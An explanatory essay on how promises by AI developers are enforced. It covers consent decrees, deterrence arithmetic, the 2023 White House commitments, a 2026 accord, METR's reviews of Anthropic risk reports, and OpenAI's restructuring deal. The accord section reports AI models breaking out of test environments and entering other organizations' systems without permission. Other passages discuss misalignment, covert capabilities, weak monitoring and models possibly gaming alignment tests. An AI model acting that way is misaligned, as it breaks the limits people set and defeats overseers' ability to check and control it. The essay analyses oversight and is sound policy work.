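# Enforcing negotiated commitments by AI developers: continuing supervision and self-executing agreements

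## How a negotiated commitment becomes enforceable

AI developers make many of their promises to other parties as part of a deal. A state attorney general may allow a corporate restructuring in return for promises about safety, a regulator may settle a complaint if the company agrees to change how it handles personal data, and a group of authors may end a lawsuit in return for payment. These promises are *negotiated commitments*, as distinct from rules a legislature imposes or policies a company adopts on its own. Signing the deal settles what the developer has promised, but not what happens if it breaks the promise, perhaps years later, when the negotiators have moved on.

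Bargainers have two main ways to make a negotiated commitment enforceable. Under *continuing supervision*, a court, an agency or an appointed monitor keeps checking compliance after signing and can order corrections. A *self-executing term* takes effect when a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs, without a new decision by any party, agency or court. For example, a developer might deposit money with an escrow agent (a neutral firm that holds it for both sides), with instructions to pay it out if a safety report has not arrived by March 1. Many agreements use both.

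### One promise in four legal forms

The value of a promise such as "we will let an outside expert check our safety tests" depends heavily on the legal form the developer gives it.

Suppose first that the developer posts the sentence on its website as a public pledge. Anyone, including journalists, rivals and former employees, can complain of a breach, but they have no contract to enforce, and the developer can delete the sentence. The main legal route in the United States is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A false statement that outside experts check the tests could fit. Lawyers would argue over whether the statement was material, since consumers may well choose a chatbot without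 considering how it was tested. A pledge is also harder to call deceptive if the developer meant it at the time and dropped it later. If the FTC wins, a first offense usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only for disobeying that order.

If the developer puts the same sentence in a private contract with a corporate customer, the customer can sue, usually in a state court, for damages or an order to perform. Outsiders generally cannot sue, even if the safety tests matter more to them than to the customer. If the customer's software works well, it may have no measurable loss to claim damages for, even though no expert looked at the tests. Contract drafters try to get round this with a *stipulated penalty*, a sum fixed in advance and due on breach, though a court may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to any likely loss.

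A *consent order* is a settlement with a government agency, which issues it as its own order and enforces it. At the FTC, the company signs an agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The agency normally takes public comments on the proposed order for thirty days and then decides whether to make it final. Such an order could require the developer to hire an *assessor*, an outside firm that reports periodically on its compliance. Members of the public can send in complaints, but only the agency can act on them. The FTC's Division of Enforcement monitors compliance and goes to court over breaches. A judge can then impose a civil penalty for each violation and issue an injunction.

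That penalty is capped at $53,088 per violation if assessed after January 17, 2025, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If shutting out the expert counts as one violation, the fine will be negligible for a large company, but if each day counts as a separate violation, the maximum total passes $50 million after 942 days.

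A *consent decree* is a settlement that a judge enters as a judgment of the court. If the developer turns the expert away, the other party, such as an attorney general who sued the developer, can take evidence of this to the same judge without filing a new lawsuit. The judge can order the developer to let the expert in and can punish a refusal as contempt of court, for instance with a fine that grows daily until the developer complies. People who were not parties to the case have to persuade a party to act or get the judge's permission to join.

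### Keeping a judge in charge, and the judge's power to loosen

A settlement reached in front of a federal judge does not automatically stay under that judge's authority. The standard case on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America* (1994). Guardian Life had ended its agency agreement with Kokkonen, who sued. The two sides settled after closing arguments and recited their terms to the judge in chambers. The judge then dismissed the case in an order that did not mention the settlement. Within weeks the parties were arguing about whether Kokkonen had to return certain files. The judge ordered compliance with the settlement, claiming an "inherent power" to do so, and an appeals court agreed.

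The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Federal courts have only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give them, and no statute gave the trial court power over the new dispute. The facts about the files were unrelated to the facts of the original suit. The only order in force dismissed the suit, and keeping the files did not violate it. The judge had known and approved the terms of the settlement, but that did not give the court jurisdiction. Such a settlement is an ordinary contract, and enforcing it is left to state courts unless there is a separate ground for federal jurisdiction.

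The parties can avoid this result by having the judge either write the settlement's terms into the dismissal order or add a clause in which the court retains jurisdiction over the settlement. A breach of the agreement is then a breach of the order, and the judge can act on it. But where the two sides end a case by joint stipulation, as they did in Kokkonen's case, the judge can do either only if both sides agree. So the weaker side has to bargain for continuing supervision too. A plaintiff who wins the promise of an expert check but forgets the clause about jurisdiction has a private contract, the second of the four forms.

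A judge who continues to supervise a commitment can also relax it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Inmates in Boston had sued over conditions in an old jail, and in 1979 local officials agreed to a decree that provided for a new one with single cells. The plan had 309 cells and relied on a forecast that the number of inmates would fall, but it rose. A first modification allowed a larger jail, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would have raised the capacity to 610. The trial judge refused, applying a strict test, taken from a 1932 meatpacking case, that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong."

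The U.S. Supreme Court held that this test was too rigid for decrees that reform public institutions. A party seeking a modification must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal is suitably tailored to the change. A change in the facts can be enough if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unmodified would harm the public interest, but not if it only makes the terms inconvenient. A party that foresaw the difficulty and signed anyway has a heavy burden to convince the court that it signed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. Because a decree is a final judgment, the modification should solve the problem that the change created and not reduce the whole bargain to the legal minimum.

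The point about foresight probably matters most for an AI developer. A company that accepts outside checks and later argues that its rivals are moving faster will have to explain why it did not expect them to. The flexible test may not even apply to it. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found lower courts divided over how far that test applies outside institutional reform, for example to antitrust decrees, which bind private companies.

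### Agreements that hold without an enforcer

A self-executing term is easy to confuse with what economists call a self-enforcing agreement. Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) describes an arrangement in which no outsider enforces the agreement, looks for violations or imposes penalties. Each party ends the relationship if and only if it would gain more by stopping now than the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing.

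A calculation with made-up figures shows how this works. Suppose that a developer could gain $50 million by cheating a business partner, who would then leave for good. The partnership is worth $10 million a year to the developer, which values money a year from now at 90% of money today. If the partnership has no end in sight, future business is worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = $90 million, and the developer keeps its word. If both sides know that the partnership will end in three years, future business under the same contract is worth only about $24 million, and the developer cheats.

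The escrow deposit described earlier does not depend on any of this. The agent pays out on March 1 whether or not the developer still cares about the relationship, because the parties arranged the consequence while both were willing. This makes a self-executing term attractive where the parties will deal with each other only once, or where one expects to stop needing the other. Its weakness is that someone has to define the trigger in advance, precisely enough that nobody needs to exercise judgment when it occurs. A report's failure to arrive by March 1 is precise enough, but deciding whether an expert's check was thorough requires judgment.

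### When compliance pays

A simple condition from the economics of deterrence puts supervision and self-executing terms on the same scale. Let *g* be what the developer gains from a breach, *d* the chance that someone detects it, *e* the chance that someone then acts on it, and *S* the cost of the sanction to the developer. A developer that cares only about money complies when

*d* × *e* × *S* > *g*.

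If dropping the outside expert saves the developer $50 million by getting a product out sooner, and the sanction is $200 million (both figures are invented), then *d* × *e* has to be above 50/200, or 0.25.

| Arrangement | *d* | *e* | Expected sanction | Result, with *g* = $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, hesitant enforcer | 0.6 | 0.3 | $36 million | Breach pays |
| Automatic term | 0.3 | 0.95 | $57 million | Compliance pays |
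| Supervision, readier enforcer | 0.6 | 0.6 | $72 million | Compliance pays |

In the first row a monitor catches most breaches, but the agency seldom acts on them because it is short of staff or has a new head with other priorities. The automatic term catches only half as many breaches but deters better, because payment almost always follows once the term is triggered. Automatic terms are not better in general, since supervision with an enforcer who acts 60% of the time deters better than either. The automatic term in the table also deters breach only by a small margin. If *d* falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the expected sanction drops to $47.5 million and breach becomes profitable again.

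The model leaves out a good deal, including the chance that a trigger goes off by mistake and punishes a developer that has kept its promise. If that happens with probability *f*, complying also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes (*d* × *e* − *f*) × *S* > *g*. With *f* at only 0.05, the automatic term's $57 million shrinks to $47 million, which is no longer enough. A human supervisor, by contrast, can review a false alarm and dismiss it.

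Other omissions are harder to quantify. The developer usually holds the evidence, so it can lower *d* itself. Sanctions may arrive years late, or never if the company has run out of money. Bad publicity may hurt more than the fine. Supervision can also fix problems early. If a monitor finds in month two that the expert has no access to the test results, the monitor can get that access restored, which may be worth more to the public than $200 million in month thirty. Sanctions are a poor substitute for prior checks when the harm would be irreversible.

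### Unequal parties

The condition takes *d*, *e* and *S* as given, but the parties bargain over them, seldom as equals. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players," such as insurance companies, who take part in many similar disputes, from "one-shotters," such as accident victims, who go to court once or rarely. Repeat players write the form contract, know the specialists, and have a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes their threats believable. They can also risk losing a case, and they settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one.

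This picture fits a large AI developer facing an injured user well, but it fits less well when the other side is a state attorney general, whose office is itself a repeat player. Galanter also noted that some one-shotters have an advantage. A party that expects no further dealings can inflict damage without fear of reprisal, though this helps only if it has the means to do so and can convince the other side that it will.

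Galanter offered all this as conjecture, and later evidence is mixed. Counts of US federal appeals decisions from 1925 to 1988 suggest that repeat players with strong organizations win more often than one-shotters with fewer resources. But *A Classic at 25* cautioned that success in court explains relatively little of why the powerful do so well in life. That seems right for negotiated commitments, most of which never reach a courtroom. The repeat player's advantage comes mostly from the drafting, where a phrase such as "reasonable access" can determine what the expert gets to see.

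One remedy in Galanter's article is to organize one-shotters into groups that can pay for monitoring and lawsuits not worth the cost to any one member. In the model, this raises both *d* and *e*. A class action does something similar by raising the stakes until the company can no longer take the risk. Another remedy is to have a public officer press the claims, but Galanter thought this typically weak, since officials have more law than they can enforce, tend to wait for complaints, and are reluctant to take established institutions to court.

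The Yale law professor Owen Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, argued more broadly that bargains between unequal parties are a poor substitute for judgments. A poorer party may be unable to gather the information it needs to predict how a trial would go. It may need money immediately and accept less than its claim is worth. Or it may be unable to afford a trial, and a defendant who knows this can reduce the offer by what the trial would have cost the plaintiff. Fiss conceded that wealth distorts trials too, but a judge can partly counter this by asking questions or calling witnesses.

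Fiss argues that settlement makes a decree harder to supervise, because the parties avoided a trial and the judge never heard the evidence. If one of them asks years later to change the decree, the judge has no basis for deciding whether the original danger has passed. In the meatpackers' case, a judge had to work out in 1960 how dangerous the industry had been in 1920. Fiss also says that judges hesitate to use the contempt power to enforce what they see as only a bargain. If he is right, even a well-drafted consent decree may have a low *e*. Retaining jurisdiction, as *Kokkonen* allows, gives the judge the power to act, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence or make the judge more willing to use contempt. Regular reports from a monitor supply some of the missing information, but only about events after the signing.

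Fiss also questioned who can give consent, and whether one attorney general should be able to bind the next. His then-recent example shows that an enforcer, like a developer, can change its mind. The US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had negotiated a consent decree that led to an affirmative action policy in Birmingham, Alabama. In March 1984, less than three years after a court approved the decree, the same division announced that it would support the white employees who were attacking the policy.

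Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied to Fiss in 1985. Writing from a religious tradition of reconciliation, they argued that he had misunderstood the purpose of settlement, which at its best repairs a relationship rather than merely ending a dispute. In their view, people find justice in their communities as well as in courts, and a judgment can leave a relationship broken. Their reply is strongest where the parties must go on living or working together. It is weaker where a promise protects people who took no part in negotiating it, as many AI safety promises do. Fiss wanted society to notice what it gives up when parties settle, but he did not want to force anyone to litigate.

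### Leverage before and after signing

*Leverage* is whatever a party can withhold or impose to make the other side keep its word, and it is often greatest just before signing. An attorney general can still refuse to approve a transaction, as those of California and Delaware could while OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with them. A plaintiff can still go to trial, and an investor can still keep the money. After signing, the approval has been given and the developer has the money. A plaintiff who has agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice," as in *Kokkonen*, cannot bring the same claim again. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in that case that some appeals courts had let a party reopen a dismissed suit after the other side broke the settlement, while others had refused, so a party cannot count on being able to reopen its suit.

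The remaining deterrent can weaken over time. A $200 million penalty may deter a developer in the year it signs but be negligible after its revenue has grown tenfold. If the gain from breach doubles to $100 million while the penalty stays the same, *d* × *e* has to reach 0.5 to deter a breach, and none of the arrangements in the table reaches that.

The weaker side can hold back some of its leverage by paying in installments, approving one step at a time, or insisting on the clause that keeps the agreement under the judge's supervision. While the developer is still eager to sign, it can also turn some of that leverage into a self-executing term, such as shares that change hands or money that an escrow agent releases on a fixed date. The weaker side has to give something up in the negotiation to get any of these protections, and a party that is desperate to close will be tempted to trade them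 away for a bigger headline promise.

Four questions about any negotiated commitment follow from all this:

1. Who sees a breach? The developer nearly always does. What matters is whether anyone else does, and how soon.
2. Who can act on it? The person who sees the breach and the person with the right to complain may be strangers to each other.
3. What happens automatically, with no new decision by anyone?
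4. What leverage remains to the weaker side once the developer has what it came for?

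## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

The White House asked leading AI companies to make public safety promises in 2023 and again in 2026. Both times the companies signed short texts that no court, agency or monitor enforces. Although a president asked for them and rival companies signed together, in law these are public pledges, the weakest form a promise can take.

### Eight promises in 2023

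In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have both employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, help people recognize AI-made audio and images, publicly report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

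The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release new models without being bound by it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Donald Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

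### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the sixteen companies could show that they had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

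The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven got no points and none got the full three. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower one fits their other figures, since the other five companies could have earned at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 available (21%). The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

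These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, possibly for good reason, since a detailed account of its defenses could help a thief. Still, for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

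The scoring was generous in other places. Eight companies got full marks for labeling AI-made content because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without those 32 points the average drops to about 50%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

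The two scorers also had to use a good deal of judgment. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, which is roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each had awarded points at random half the time. The researchers mostly blame the wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "empower" a trust and safety team.

So the 53% is a rough figure. The broad pattern is more believable, partly because a reporter for MIT Technology Review put the question directly to the seven original signatories in 2024, and Wang and colleagues say the six replies largely agree with their own results. The companies had done more about testing and watermarking than about sharing information or rewarding outside reports. But the replies, too, were the companies' own accounts.

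Neither inquiry could establish whether the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, for example, which is also good advertising.

Regardless of the scores, nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises or to inform the public about it, so the researchers had to piece together evidence from company web pages. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they had been kept, and suggest that companies report publicly on their progress, for example six months after signing.

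### The accord of September 2026

The second set of promises followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

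The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promised to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
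3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess the same thing;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

The accord contains no penalties and, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it is very hard for somebody to come in and examine such complex models. The remark is odd because the companies promise in the accord to allow such examinations.

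Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part test of accountability. Someone must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The accord could improve on 2023 in the first part, because an auditor would see things that companies do not publish. The board committee can demand a justification from managers and in principle impose consequences on them, but it is part of the company. The accord gives nobody outside the company either power. An auditor raises *d*, the chance of detection, but if nobody acts on the findings, *e* is zero and so is the expected sanction.

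The most likely outside enforcer is the FTC, which has power over deceptive claims. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats this power as the way a voluntary promise might become enforceable. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC. The wording would not help the FTC either, because lawyers can argue for years about whether a company's controls were "robust."

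### Dates without consequences

On December 3, 2026, officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The right-hand column below gives the main points that neither the accord nor the December statement settles.

| What each company is to do | By | Still open |
|---|---|---|
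| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Access, independence, publication, and when the audit must finish |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | How long the roadmap may run |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | Who judges whether the standards are high enough |
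| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | What the committee must do about a bad finding |

The last item is less firm than the rest. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. Because nobody has set a date for finishing the audits, the committee could meet on time and review the company's compliance without an auditor's report.

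The dates are still an improvement, because on January 1 a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. If a company falsely says it has hired one, the FTC would have a far easier case than it would over "robust" controls. But a company that misses the December 31 deadline does not automatically pay anything or lose any right or permission.

### What an auditor can find out

The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as companies under FTC orders do with their required assessors. The accord sets no standard for an auditor's qualifications or independence. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs such rules, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them. The writer has a commercial interest, but the argument seems right, because if any firm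 can call itself an auditor, a company in a hurry has good reason to hire a cheap and undemanding one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which mentions the accord, lists what a good evaluator needs: expertise, independence (including no equity in the company), sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have laptops and office space from Anthropic and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker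 terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order changes, while METR is there by invitation and can only publish. The other five signatories do not have to offer anything similar.

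METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on weaker terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued in eight numbered claims that there was little danger from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring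 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that last conclusion. But the reviewers had only the company's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion but not whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. That is reassuring about this review but offers little reassurance about the veto, because the public might never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

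Reviewers can sometimes get a company to change what it says. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report. The second anticipated changes by Anthropic to the public text.

In November METR published a review for which it had much more access, including unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but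 defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could also give either of them.

The same project produced a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on November 5, 113 days after that date. It had no automatic consequences, and Anthropic could still decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed.

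Even a well-placed auditor of AI companies lacks the kind of agreed standard that financial auditors check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that can be cleanly verified. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has a safety control, and perhaps that it works as designed, but cannot say whether it is enough.

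### Whether such accords are worth having

The best argument for the accord is that it was achievable. Six companies signed one page in a day, and 65 days later they had agreed on dates. Congress was at an impasse, Trump opposed federal legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. Companies that would have fought a statute for years may well sign a one-page agreement without penalties, and they then have to set up a team and hire an auditor. But it is hard to know whether they would have refused binding terms, since the White House did not propose any in September. At least one signatory, Anthropic, does not object to all legislation and has drafted its own federal bill, though the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought that it was not clearly better than no bill,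 given how much state law it would have displaced.

The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, adds that audits can catch faulty procedures before anyone is hurt, and that companies can pick an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. After an accident, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. A court might also treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, including for companies that never signed. The accord could then have some legal force, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

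Supporters also present the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start," and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The National Law Review writes that the accord may matter more as a model for later regulation than for what it does now. The 2023 commitments are a reason for doubt, because they too were supposed to last until regulation arrived, and three years later Congress had not agreed on any. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for the missing federal law, but a stopgap can make the lack of a law easier to accept. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

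Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. The race is a serious problem for voluntary promises because a company that keeps its word slows itself down, while one that has not signed, or has quietly stopped complying, does not. Companies also drop promises that they made alone. thezvi reprints a criticism that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

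The government has plenty of leverage over the signatories, but that leverage is not tied to the accord. The Cato Institute points to the export controls the government has used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and asks whether a company that fell short could face something similar. No document specifies what would count as falling short or which sanction would follow. Officials could therefore overlook a serious breach by a company they like and punish a trivial one by a company they don't, without breaking any term that the companies or the public could cite.

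## OpenAI's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI made written commitments about who controls the company and how it makes decisions about safety. The White House did not use this kind of leverage in 2026.

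### The bargain

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary, but the nonprofit structure made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI adopted a new plan in which the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written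 into its charter, and the nonprofit would keep control.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had influence over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity has no owners who can sue if its managers misuse its assets. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion.

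The California agreement is dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents have nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

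The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract. No judge entered it as a judgment, so breaching it is not contempt of court. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, but most of the commitments concern what the PBC, which builds and sells the models, will do. If the PBC does not meet one, the nonprofit has to use its control to make it comply.

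### Who controls the company

That control comes from a special class of shares called Class N and does not depend on the 26% stake. As long as the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them (paragraph 2). The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change (paragraph 7):

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
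- rewriting the article of its charter that states its mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for one class of stock used in acquisitions
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

These approval rights are the closest the memorandum comes to a self-executing term. If the nonprofit's board does nothing, the change cannot lawfully go ahead, and nobody has to detect a breach or persuade an official to act. But the board can also approve the change or give up the Class N shares altogether.

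Paragraph 8 contains the rule that Not For Private Gain considers most important. The PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest." This is unusually strict, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public purpose against profit. Breaches would be hard to prove, however. A director who votes to release a risky model can say that humanity will benefit from having it sooner, and only private messages or testimony would show that money influenced the vote. The text also does not define "safety and security."

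The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI, but a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) points out that neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Paragraph 8 partly addresses this by specifying when directors must consider only the mission, but it does not specify how much risk the mission allows.

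Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and must send the contract to the attorney general. The committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Other committee members can sit on both boards.

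The committee has real power over releases, and Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for it. But its authority comes from a 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC, and the nonprofit's board could narrow that authority. The attorney general would have to receive advance notice of any material change, but there is no minimum notice period and the attorney general has no right to refuse the change.

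The remaining structural terms vary in how easily an outsider could check them. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on the PBC's board (paragraph 14), which anyone can check by comparing the two boards' member lists. Most PBC directors have to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent (paragraph 15). The PBC has to supply staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree (paragraph 13). That is a strong right, but someone at the nonprofit has to use it. The promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers (paragraph 12) sets no standard, so almost any measure would satisfy it.

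### What the attorneys general can see

Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI also has to give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." This could be read broadly to cover any serious safety incident, or so narrowly that a presentation would satisfy it. The paragraph lists no documents, gives the office no right to inspect systems or interview engineers, and sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

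The second supervisory term requires the nonprofit to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California (paragraph 19). The notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed (paragraph 20). The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit, so a shortage of public money need not prevent a review.

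Notice is much weaker than approval, though. If the attorney general's office does nothing for 21 days, the nonprofit can go ahead. To stop it, the office would have to find a legal ground and get a judge to act in time. The nonprofit pays for the office's experts to review the listed corporate changes, but not to examine a security failure, a model release or the committee's work.

The third term requires the PBC to publish a report for the public at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward its mission (paragraph 17). The parties did not specify what the report should cover or who should check it.

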